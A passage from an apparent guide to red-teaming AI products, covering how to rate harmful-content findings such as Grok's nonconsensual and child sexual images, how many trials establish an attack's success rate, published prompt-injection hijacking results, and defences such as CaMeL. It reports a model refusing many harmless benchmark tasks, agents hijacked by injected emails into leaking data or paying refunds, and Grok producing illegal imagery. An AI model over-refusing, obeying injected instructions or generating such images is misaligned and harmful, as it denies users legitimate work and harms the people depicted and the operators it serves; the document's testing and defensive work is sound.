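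Text isn't always in the second class either. It was already an offence in the UK to possess written advice on sexually abusing children. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the new Act extends this offence to advice on making AI-generated abuse images.

### Why vendors leave content out of their tiers

Microsoft marks content problems only as in or out of scope for investigation and gives them no severity rating. It calls this "an emerging space" and considers the depth of the model's answer, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user was interacting with the model. Its security team doesn't accept reports of child abuse material, and sends people to the reporting features in its products or to a separate complaints page. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but the law is a likely reason, since security reports normally include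 evidence and here the evidence would be an illegal image.

Red Hat counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. It puts harmful content under "AI safety", which it defines as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope described in the model card, a document about what the model is for. This definition leaves a gap, because if a model's card allowed sexual images of anyone, the model would be working as intended when it generated a fake nude of a stranger, and that wouldn't count as a safety issue either.

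Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for content problems. Google wants people to report these inside the product, with details of the model and the context. Another argument for the exclusion is that people can reword a jailbreak endlessly, so a company that paid for each version could pay for the same weakness many times.

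Intigriti, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, does rate content, but it doesn't use CVSS, under which illegal content can score 0.0. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) explains that each Intigriti customer defines its own worst outcomes in advance, so hateful text in the marketing for a children's book would rank above the same text on an internal page. Barlow also argues that rewards should depend on the harm and how repeatable it is, and that a crude jailbreak can be worth more than a clever one. That seems right. But Intigriti sells this service, and its ratings reflect what a finding would have cost the customer. The harm to a child whose face appears in an abuse image is just as great if the customer loses no money.

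The vendors have good reasons to keep content findings out of a vulnerability database or a bounty table, but those reasons are weaker when a team is deciding whether to release a product. If content findings have no severity tier, the rule "fix before deployment" never applies to them, and a tool that produces illegal images could pass every security check.

In the EU, releasing such a tool can itself be illegal. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a ban on AI-generated child abuse material and on sexual or intimate content made without consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Kitson (2026) writes in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against creating this material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum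 fine at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Reserving the critical tier mostly for the first class keeps the number of critical findings small, and a company can often deal with those by removing a feature. The main objection to using the tier is that it could block every release, because nobody can stop every jailbreak. That would happen if testers applied it to everything a model shouldn't say.

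### The Grok images

The best-known failure of this kind needed no jailbreak at first. In December 2025, all users of Grok, the chatbot on X, got tools for generating and editing images. Anyone could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it in plain words to undress them or put them in a sexual pose, and the results appeared publicly on X. Most of the victims were women, and some were children.

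Grok's developer, then called xAI and now SpaceX Super Intelligence, had promoted it as less restricted than other chatbots. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) covers a lawsuit in which Virginia quotes Grok's published instructions to "assume good intent" and their statement that words such as "teenage" don't necessarily mean that someone is under age. Virginia also alleges that the company left out safeguards that most major developers use. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

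AI Forensics, a European non-profit, was one of two groups that tried to measure the scale. It studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of those people presented as women. These figures indicate what people were using the tool for, but they don't give a total or show how many images were illegal. The new EU ban, for example, refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, so it probably wouldn't cover every picture of someone in swimwear.

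The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated a total by scaling up from a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok had posted over 11 days. It arrived at about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The second figure implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so by chance alone the true number could easily be anywhere from 18,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes that "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were made, which is stronger than the estimate supports. The researchers judged age by appearance, and not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of abuse material.

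The company first limited image generation to paying users, which "simply made that generation profitable", according to Virginia's lawsuit. By 15 January X had told Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). Virginia alleges that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, and that the company was slow to act when users traded jailbreaks.

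Further evidence suggests that the changes were incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when the user said those people hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website, while guides to bypassing the restrictions circulated openly. The developer says that it tightened its protections promptly, that such images have no place on X or in Grok, and that the people who make them should be prosecuted.

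Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and several other authorities opened investigations. The table shows the latest reported status of three of the main cases.

| Authority | What the case is about | Latest position | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Whether X met its duties to protect people from illegal content | Opened on 12 January 2026; by 14 October Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X broke the rules | £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
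| European Commission | Whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of its service | Still open on 3 December 2026 | Up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
| Virginia and Oregon | Whether the companies misled consumers about their safeguards | Both states sued on 23 November 2026 | $2,500 per wilful violation and the return of profits in Virginia; Oregon makes a similar request |

CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* mentions an inquiry in California. SpaceX has put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the developer sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material, the first case of its kind. The courts may find the user, the company or both liable, but that won't change how severe the weakness was.

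The UK case also shows that a product's legal duties can depend heavily on its design. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act has limits for AI chatbots. The Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, as they do on X, so a chatbot that shows its pictures only to the person who asked for them can avoid many of the same duties, even though the person pictured may be harmed either way.

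Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk assessment reports X had produced under EU law covered Grok, although it was built into the platform. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". A tester could have found the weakness with one ordinary request and a photo of a willing colleague, so the company either didn't run this test or didn't act on the result.

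### What the law lets testers do

If a tester asks a model for a child abuse image and it produces one, the tester may have committed a crime by making the image and another by keeping it as evidence. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office accepted that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk. As a result, developers couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

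Criminals do not face this difficulty. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase in the government's factsheet implies that the IWF found about 13 in 2024.

The UK has passed a law to let some testers work legally. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced that ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to carry out testing. The provision also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Under the memorandum's plan, authorised testers would have a defence to the relevant offences if they met the government's conditions. They might have to pay fees, and the government could make it an offence to break the conditions. A group of experts was to help design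 safeguards to prevent leaks of illegal material and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which contains the provision, became law on 29 April 2026, but each tester still needs authorisation from ministers, who must first write regulations and get Parliament's approval. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that only certain parts of the Act came into force on 29 June. A company without written authorisation should assume that the ordinary offences still apply to its testers.

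The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence that a careless red team could commit. It makes it illegal to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child abuse images, including a program or an online service, with a maximum sentence of five years. In August 2026 the official text still marked this offence as not in force. According to the government's factsheet, the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose and won't criminalise developers whose models other people misuse. But a tester who retrained a model to see how easily it could learn to make such images might well be adapting a "thing" under the Act. There is a defence for people working to prevent or investigate crime, but the accused has to prove it, so it would be a poor basis for a test plan.

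US federal law is no more helpful to testers, because the relevant offences have no general exception for safety testing. It bans computer-generated sexual images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A separate offence covers obscene images more broadly. The Supreme Court struck down an earlier, wider ban in 2002, so the law on wholly invented children is less settled than in the UK. One narrow defence applies to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, which might cover an accident but not a planned series of tests.

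### Lawful stand-ins and classifiers

Testers without authorisation can still learn a lot from lawful substitutes. Suppose the shop sells clothes and plans to add a fitting-room tool that takes a customer's photo and shows them wearing a coat or a dress.

The safest test replaces the image generator with a dummy that always returns a blank square, so no illegal image is created. The tester sends requests the tool should refuse and counts how many reach the dummy. This tests the model's refusals and any filter on incoming requests, but not the images the real generator would have produced. A lawyer should approve the requests first, since text can be illegal too.

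The tester can also ask the real generator for something lawful that it should still refuse. A virtual fitting room has no reason to show anyone naked, so the tester can check whether it will undress an adult who doesn't exist. If it does, the rule against nudity has failed, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for a real customer. Reuters reporters did something similar with Grok, using photos of themselves and of colleagues who had consented, while telling Grok that the people in the photos hadn't.

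To check whether the tool accepts photos of children, the tester can upload an ordinary photo of a fully dressed child, with a parent's permission, and ask to see a different coat. A tool meant only for adults should reject the photo. If it accepts the photo and has also undressed an invented adult in a separate test, the shop should treat this as a critical finding, without anyone ever trying the two together. The evidence is indirect because nobody can lawfully demonstrate the illegal result without an authorisation. Some developers will object that the result is unproven, but it would be unreasonable to release the tool for that reason.

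A classifier, which is a program that labels an image as allowed or forbidden, can delete illegal test images before a person sees them, but the model will still have made them, and deleting them may not undo the offence. Classifiers are more useful as part of the product, where they can check each picture before the customer gets it. Because the shop can't test how often its classifier misses illegal pictures, it needs that figure from a supplier who has worked with the police or another body allowed to hold them. The shop can use lawful pictures to measure how often the classifier blocks an innocent one.

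Another common check matches pictures against a database of known abuse images, but it can't detect images newly generated by a model. The UK's border police have the same problem when they scan travellers' phones, because the scan finds only images already in the police database.

A model can unexpectedly produce something illegal even during a lawful test, so the shop needs a plan for this. The tester should stop at once, and shouldn't take a screenshot or attach the image to a bug report. The time, model version and request number are enough to identify what happened. A lawyer then has to decide quickly whether to delete the image or preserve it for the authorities, because the rules differ between countries. In the US, for example, online services that know of apparent child abuse material must report it to a national clearing house and preserve what they reported.

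### Rating a content finding

Five questions can replace the missing severity scale: is the output illegal, does it directly cause harm, how easily can someone get it, how many people can it reach, and how much does it add to what people could already do? The table applies them to two findings in the shop. In the first, the fitting-room tool undresses an adult when given an ordinary request. In the second, a customer uses a long jailbreak to make the support agent write a fake message from a bank.

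| Question | Fitting room undresses an adult | Agent writes a fake bank message |
|---|---|---|
| Illegality | Illegal to create in the UK without consent; banned for AI systems in the EU | Lawful for a tester to make, though using it for fraud is a crime |
| Directness | The picture itself harms the person in it | Somebody has to send it, and a victim has to believe it |
| Ease | One ordinary request | A long jailbreak that often fails |
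| Reach | Anyone with a photo, against any adult | Whoever the fraudster can contact |
| Added capability | Some, since the user needs no skill or special app | Almost none, since fraudsters can write their own |
| Rating | Critical | Low |

As with the ranking of the shop's tools, a starting tier works better than a points total. Illegality and directness should set that tier. Content that is unlawful to make and harms someone directly starts at critical, content that helps a crime starts at medium, and content that only breaks company policy starts at low. The other three answers can then move the rating, usually by one tier. The fake bank message drops from medium to low because it is hard to get and adds almost nothing.

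A finding of child abuse material should stay critical even if producing it takes a difficult jailbreak, because a determined offender will keep trying and may share the method once it works. For other illegal content, the rating can reasonably drop to high if the jailbreak rarely works.

The capability a model adds matters most when its content helps someone commit a crime. Microsoft's scope rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content cover only information that isn't readily available to the public. This limit is sensible, because repeating a school textbook doesn't make anyone more dangerous. If a model gives substantial new help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the finding should be critical even if the text itself is lawful. This is one case where the rating should rise by more than one tier. Few security teams can judge such an answer themselves,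 so they should pass it to a specialist without circulating it.

The same argument doesn't excuse illegal images. Although other websites already undress people in photos, each new picture from the shop's fitting room harms the person in it. A customer who would never have looked for such a website might also try undressing someone in a photo if a clothes shop made it possible.

These ratings apply only to the findings as described. If the customer could also make the support agent send the fake bank message to other customers from the shop's address, nobody would have to copy the message or find victims. The shop should then rate the finding as a hijacked email tool, which could make it critical.

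## How many trials show that an attack works or has been stopped

The same refund email from a tester can get an agent to move the fake money in one run and fail in the next. The software that runs a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs can produce different text after a few words. The agent may also find different data in the database the second time.

One success proves that the attack is possible. If marker records have reached the tester's server, the tester can also rate the severity of the leak. But one success in one try is consistent with any true success rate from about 2.5 percent upwards, so the tester doesn't know how often the attack works. One failure is even weaker evidence, because an attack that works half the time has a 50 percent chance of failing on a single try.

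### Counting successes and clean tries

If an attack's true success rate is p, and no try affects the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 2 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of failing a hundred times in a row, and so an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in those hundred tries.

If a tester sends 300 attack emails and none works, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the attack's true success rate is below about 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, 300 failures in a row would happen only 4.9 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

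| Clean tries in the test | Highest rate they leave plausible | Chance that 100 malicious emails succeed at least once at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The shop's agent handles 1,000 emails a day, so an attacker could probably send a hundred malicious ones over a week without anyone noticing. Even if 300 test attacks have all failed, the shop can't rule out a 63 percent chance that at least one of the hundred would succeed. If each malicious email has only a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker who sends one a day has a 31 percent chance of succeeding within a year.

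Estimates from small samples are just as imprecise when the attack works. Five successes in ten tries are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. If the true rate were 19 percent, a tester would see five or more successes only about one time in 40, and if it were 81 percent, five or fewer would be equally rare.

The number of tries needed to show that a repair has worked depends on how often the attack worked before. Without a repair, an attack that worked half the time would fail ten times in a row in only about one of 1,000 tests, so ten failed attempts in a row are convincing. An attack that worked 2 percent of the time would fail all ten tries 82 percent of the time even without a repair, so the tester would need about 150 failed attempts in a row. Dividing 3 by the old success rate gives the approximate number needed. If the old rate is uncertain, it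 is safer to use the low end of its range. For an attack that succeeded in five of ten tries, that means about 16 failed attempts in a row.

### Why the tries are not independent

These calculations assume that every try has the same chance of success. If the chances vary, the overall success rate can be far from the rate a particular attacker would get. Suppose the tester writes 30 versions of the refund email and sends each one ten times. Six of the 300 emails work, which is 2 percent, but all six are copies of one version. If that version's true success rate is 60 percent, an attacker who finds it has a 94 percent chance of at least one success in three emails. An attacker using one of the other versions might send hundreds and get nothing.

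Published results cluster in the same way. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with no extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would have given a 99 percent chance of at least one success, but after 200 attempts the figure was only 78.6 percent. The attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios and never in others, since 78.6 percent is 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind use 14 scenarios.

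In the coding test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 9.26 percent of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. The share of attempts is more useful for estimating how soon an attack will work, while the share of scenarios is more useful for judging how much of the system is exposed.

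In the shop example, sending 300 copies of one email gives a good estimate of how often that email works, but little evidence about other emails. The tester should try many wordings, tools and kinds of instruction, then repeat the attacks that work. Their success rates should be measured only on the repeats, because the version that does best out of 30 does so partly by luck.

A public challenge in 2026 closely resembled the shop's situation. Willison (2026) describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to extract a secret from it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6. In the computer-use test, 17.8 percent of single attempts against the same model succeeded, so the success rate depends on the whole set-up and not just the model.

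The shortcut puts the success rate below 0.05 percent after 6,000 failed attempts, but only for attackers and emails like those in the challenge. Willison thinks developers' efforts to train models against injections are working, but he still advises against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. The shop's agent may also be easier to fool, since its job includes looking up customers and paying refunds.

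### Attackers who adapt

Many tests reuse old attacks, which developers may already have trained their models to resist, so the results can be misleading. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute compared old and new attacks in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). The best existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 percent of the time. The best attack they wrote for that model succeeded 81 percent of the time, on tasks they had not used to develop it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks also get past defences that had looked strong.

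Those models are out of date, but the gap persists in newer ones. Gray Swan, a security company, supplied the attacker for Anthropic's coding test, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. In the same 40 scenarios, the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 rose from 9.26 to 56.87 percent. With thinking switched on, Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the old attacker, which succeeded 2.68 percent of the time, but it looked less safe against the new one, which succeeded 90.93 percent of the time.

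Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test and real attackers rarely get 200 attempts at a target they know. This is a fair point about the absolute numbers, but it doesn't make the old attacker's low numbers more reliable, since that attacker had the same advantages.

In the stronger test, attacks on Fable 5.1 also succeeded only when an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the request. Opus 4.8 takes over when a safety filter flags a request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. A tester should therefore attack the complete product and record which model answered each request.

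CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) separates known attacks from new ones in its results for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. For each model it tested, CAISI picked the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured it on another, so that a lucky result in the first set wouldn't inflate the success rate. The tests covered four malicious tasks, with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events or documents. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, so this test alone would have given a rate of zero. CAISI then had an automated system search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other downloadable models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

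### Mistakes by automatic judges

For refunds and marker records, a program can check whether the fake money moved or the marker arrived. Written content is harder to count, so testers often ask another language model to judge whether each reply is harmful. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks, compared its judge with human labels on 279 samples. The judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless samples, a false positive rate of 9.6 percent, and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones, a false negative rate of 14.8 percent. The paper gives a formula for the effect on the results:

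Observed rate = (1 − false negative rate) × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

With this judge, a jailbreak that actually works 2 percent of the time would appear to work 11 percent of the time, and about 85 percent of the recorded successes would be attempts that failed. Even after a fix that stopped the jailbreak completely, the measured success rate would be nearly 10 percent. The same errors matter much less for an attack that works half the time, which would appear to work 47 percent of the time.

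Many tests count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of the model's replies, so repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. If the judge's errors are independent, ten harmless replies have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

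Changing the judge can also change which model looks weaker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64 and 36 percent. For a finding that could be critical, a person should read every flagged reply that can legally be viewed and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

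### OpenAI's 50 percent bar

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for reports of ways to abuse its products. It covers injected text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, but the behaviour must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the company pays up to $7,500 for high-severity, consistently reproducible reports that include clear recommendations.

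The bar makes sense for sorting incoming reports. If an attack works half the time, an employee who tries it five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 2 percent of the time, the chance is only 10 percent, and the employee can't easily tell a rare attack from an invented one. The bar also discourages people from sending in a screenshot of a single lucky success.

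OpenAI's 50 percent rule is less exact than it sounds because it doesn't specify a number of tries. If OpenAI asked for five successes in ten, an attack with a true success rate of 30 percent would pass about 15 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 50 percent would fail 38 percent of the time. Even 50 successes in 100 tries are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

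OpenAI doesn't present its 50 percent bar as a release standard, and it would be a poor one. The bar measures how easily OpenAI's staff can reproduce an attack, but an attacker needs only one success. An email that extracts the shop's customer list 2 percent of the time falls far below the bar but would probably work at least once in a hundred tries.

### Hijacking rates measured in 2026

The largest public test of agent hijacking was a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. The 464 contestants hid instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that an agent would read. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus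 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants hijacked every model at least once.

The success rate depends on what counts as a success and whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16 percent of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, and a shop that loses its customer list is harmed whether or not the agent mentions it. Contestants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, so the overall rate is 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions.

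In other respects the contest favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. The researchers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. They also reran some of the successful attacks. Many failed the second time on the same model, but at least half of the reruns on the Claude and GPT models worked.

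Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark whose results developers report in their system cards. The table lists those results alongside the other 2026 tests. Anthropic's figures are for Fable 5.1 without its special protections against prompt injection.

| Test | Attacks | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest (Dziemian and colleagues) | Written by 464 people | 13 models from 2025 | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
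| Gray Swan benchmark (Anthropic) | 1,804 selected from contests | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% in one try, 0.7% within 10, 1.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan benchmark (OpenAI) | 1,810 selected from contests | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% within 15 tries |
| Coding (Anthropic) | Automated attacker, old and new versions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% and 56.87% of attempts |
| Computer use (Anthropic) | Automated attacker | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% of attempts |
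| Browser use (Anthropic) | Developed against an older Claude model | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% of attempts |
| Public attacks (CAISI) | Best of 31 | GLM-5.2 | 0% |

Attack success rates for Fable 5.1 range from 0.07 to 56.87 percent depending on the test, so a rate means very little unless the test is named. The 0.07 percent is two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts. Five attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise.

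Models are getting harder to hijack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 27.0 percent within 15 tries for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, about three times Astra's rate. In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. At the remaining failure rate of 0.21 percent, an attacker would have a 19 percent chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported that a selected set of attacks broke most models nearly every time within ten tries. The tests differ, but probably not by enough to explain the whole improvement.

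The two developers' benchmark results are not directly comparable, because the sets of attacks differ slightly and each company tested with its own safeguards. Anthropic also leaves out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tuned to a model make it look worse than its rivals. The benchmark can help the shop choose a model, but it can't replace a test of the shop's own agent.

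### Reporting the rate beside the severity

A report should give the success rate on its own line beside the severity, and the rate shouldn't change the tier. An attack that leaks 200,000 records once in 300 tries is a critical finding with a low success rate, and calling it "medium" would hide both the severity and the rate. If a scale already accounts for ease of attack, as AIVSS does with its adjustment for known exploits, the tester should apply it as written without further changes.

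Each malicious result needs its own line. CAISI's 2025 test had an average success rate of 57 percent over five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, so the average revealed little about the danger. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 percent. The number of tries an attacker gets therefore belongs in the report as well. An entry for the shop might look like this:

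| Line in the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Severity | Critical: a stranger obtains the customer list without a click |
| First round | 6 successes in 300 tries, all from one of 30 wordings |
| Fresh tries of that wording | 52 successes in 100; true rate between about 42 and 62 percent |
| Attacker | One tester, two days, knew the names of the tools |
| How the tester counted | Marker records arrived at the test server |
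| System | Model version, settings, instructions, safeguards and date |

The last line is easy to neglect. Gray Swan discovered that some Claude runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic was able to publish corrected results only because someone had checked what the test had run.

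## Fixing a critical finding

A good way to compare fixes for a critical finding is to ask how many attacks each would stop besides the one the tester demonstrated. For example, when a tester shows that a stranger's email can extract the customer list, the quickest fix is to block that email, but this achieves little because the stranger can write another.

### Seven kinds of fix

The table ranks seven kinds of fix by how much of the problem each one fixes, though the order is a judgement. Filtering and training mostly make the model harder to fool, while the other five limit the damage once an attack has fooled it. Most teams will need several of these fixes at once.

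| Fix | Example in the shop | Cost in usefulness | Helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool or data source | Take away file deletion | The agent can't do that job at all | All three kinds of finding |
| Block the way out | Send email only to the address on the customer's order, with no outside links or images | The agent can't write to couriers or send tracking links | Leaks |
| Keep untrusted text away from decisions about tools | The model that chooses the tools never reads the email | Unusual requests go to staff, and replies take longer | Leaks and hijacked tools |
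| Limit permissions | Open one customer's record at a time, and refund only the original card | Staff handle the exceptions | Leaks and hijacked tools |
| Ask a person to confirm | An employee approves each refund | Staff time and delay | Hijacked tools, and leaks if the employee sees the data |
| Filter | A classifier blocks suspicious emails or forbidden pictures | Some innocent material gets blocked | All three, unreliably |
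| Train the model further | The developer teaches it to ignore injected instructions | It may refuse harmless work | All three, unreliably |

The shop mainly wants its agent to tell people where their parcels are, so it would lose almost nothing by removing the agent's ability to delete files. Blocking the routes by which data can leave the system helps a lot against leaks, but it doesn't prevent deletion, which doesn't require sending data out.

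Limiting permissions ranks lower because the attack still works, though it does less damage. It is often the best place to start, since it takes little work. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the task at hand, and controls placed as close as possible to the effect they limit. The shop's payment software should therefore enforce the refund cap, because an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore its instructions. Caps don't prevent every unauthorised action. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices tries to renew a subscription. The supplier and the amount are both allowed, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract.

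Asking a person to approve the agent's actions works only if the person pays attention. Spending 30 seconds on each of the agent's 1,000 daily emails would take an employee more than eight hours, and the employee would soon stop reading them. Approval works better when it is reserved for refunds and other rare actions, and when the employee is shown the amount, the order and the destination. OpenAI also notes that approving a message doesn't undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive records, which may still leak by another route.

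Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against fixed attacks and against attacks tailored to each system. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0 percent of the tailored ones. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also cut the agents' success at ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half. With Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call, tailored attacks on the same model succeeded 7.7 percent of the time, and success at ordinary tasks fell by at most 7 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini is old and easy to manipulate, so the comparison between defences matters more than the absolute rates.

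Newer models resist known attacks much better, probably in large part because of training. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 attack cases on five models. With no added defence, the attacks hijacked GPT-4.1 in 36.1 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in none, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, but it may have recognised the test, so it might be less cautious in a real shop. The shop usually can't retrain a commercial model, so in practice this fix means switching to another one.

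The ranking fits illegal content less well. The attacker is usually the user, so there is no trusted request to protect from someone else's text, and the output itself does the harm. If the shop keeps the feature, it has to rely heavily on filtering and training. Redesigning the feature may be better. For example, the fitting-room tool could ask for a customer's measurements and show the coat on a drawn figure, so nobody could upload a photo of a real person.

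### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from decisions about tools and also checks where data goes. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison for an assistant with two models, only one of which can use tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, illustrates it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

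1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email. It has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an email address.
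4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a written policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients, it blocks the message or asks the user.

A hidden instruction in the email can't add a step to the program, but it could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had this weakness, and CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to catch the swapped address.

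The shop can't adopt the design unchanged, because CaMeL starts from a trusted request and the shop's requests come from strangers. The shop would have to write the request itself, for example "answer the sender's question about their own order". The quarantined model could then sort each email into three groups (parcel, refund or other), and the agent would follow fixed steps for each group. Anything unusual would go to an employee. The agent would lose some flexibility, but a stranger's email could no longer make it export the customer table, because none of the fixed steps include an export.

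The stranger could still write an email that gets sorted as a refund. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering", because the attacker picks among steps already in the plan. The refund step therefore still needs its own check, such as looking up the courier's delivery status.

### What later tests of CaMeL found

According to the DeepMind paper, CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of attacks on agents. The paper also says that prompt injection is not fully solved, because someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests start approving everything.

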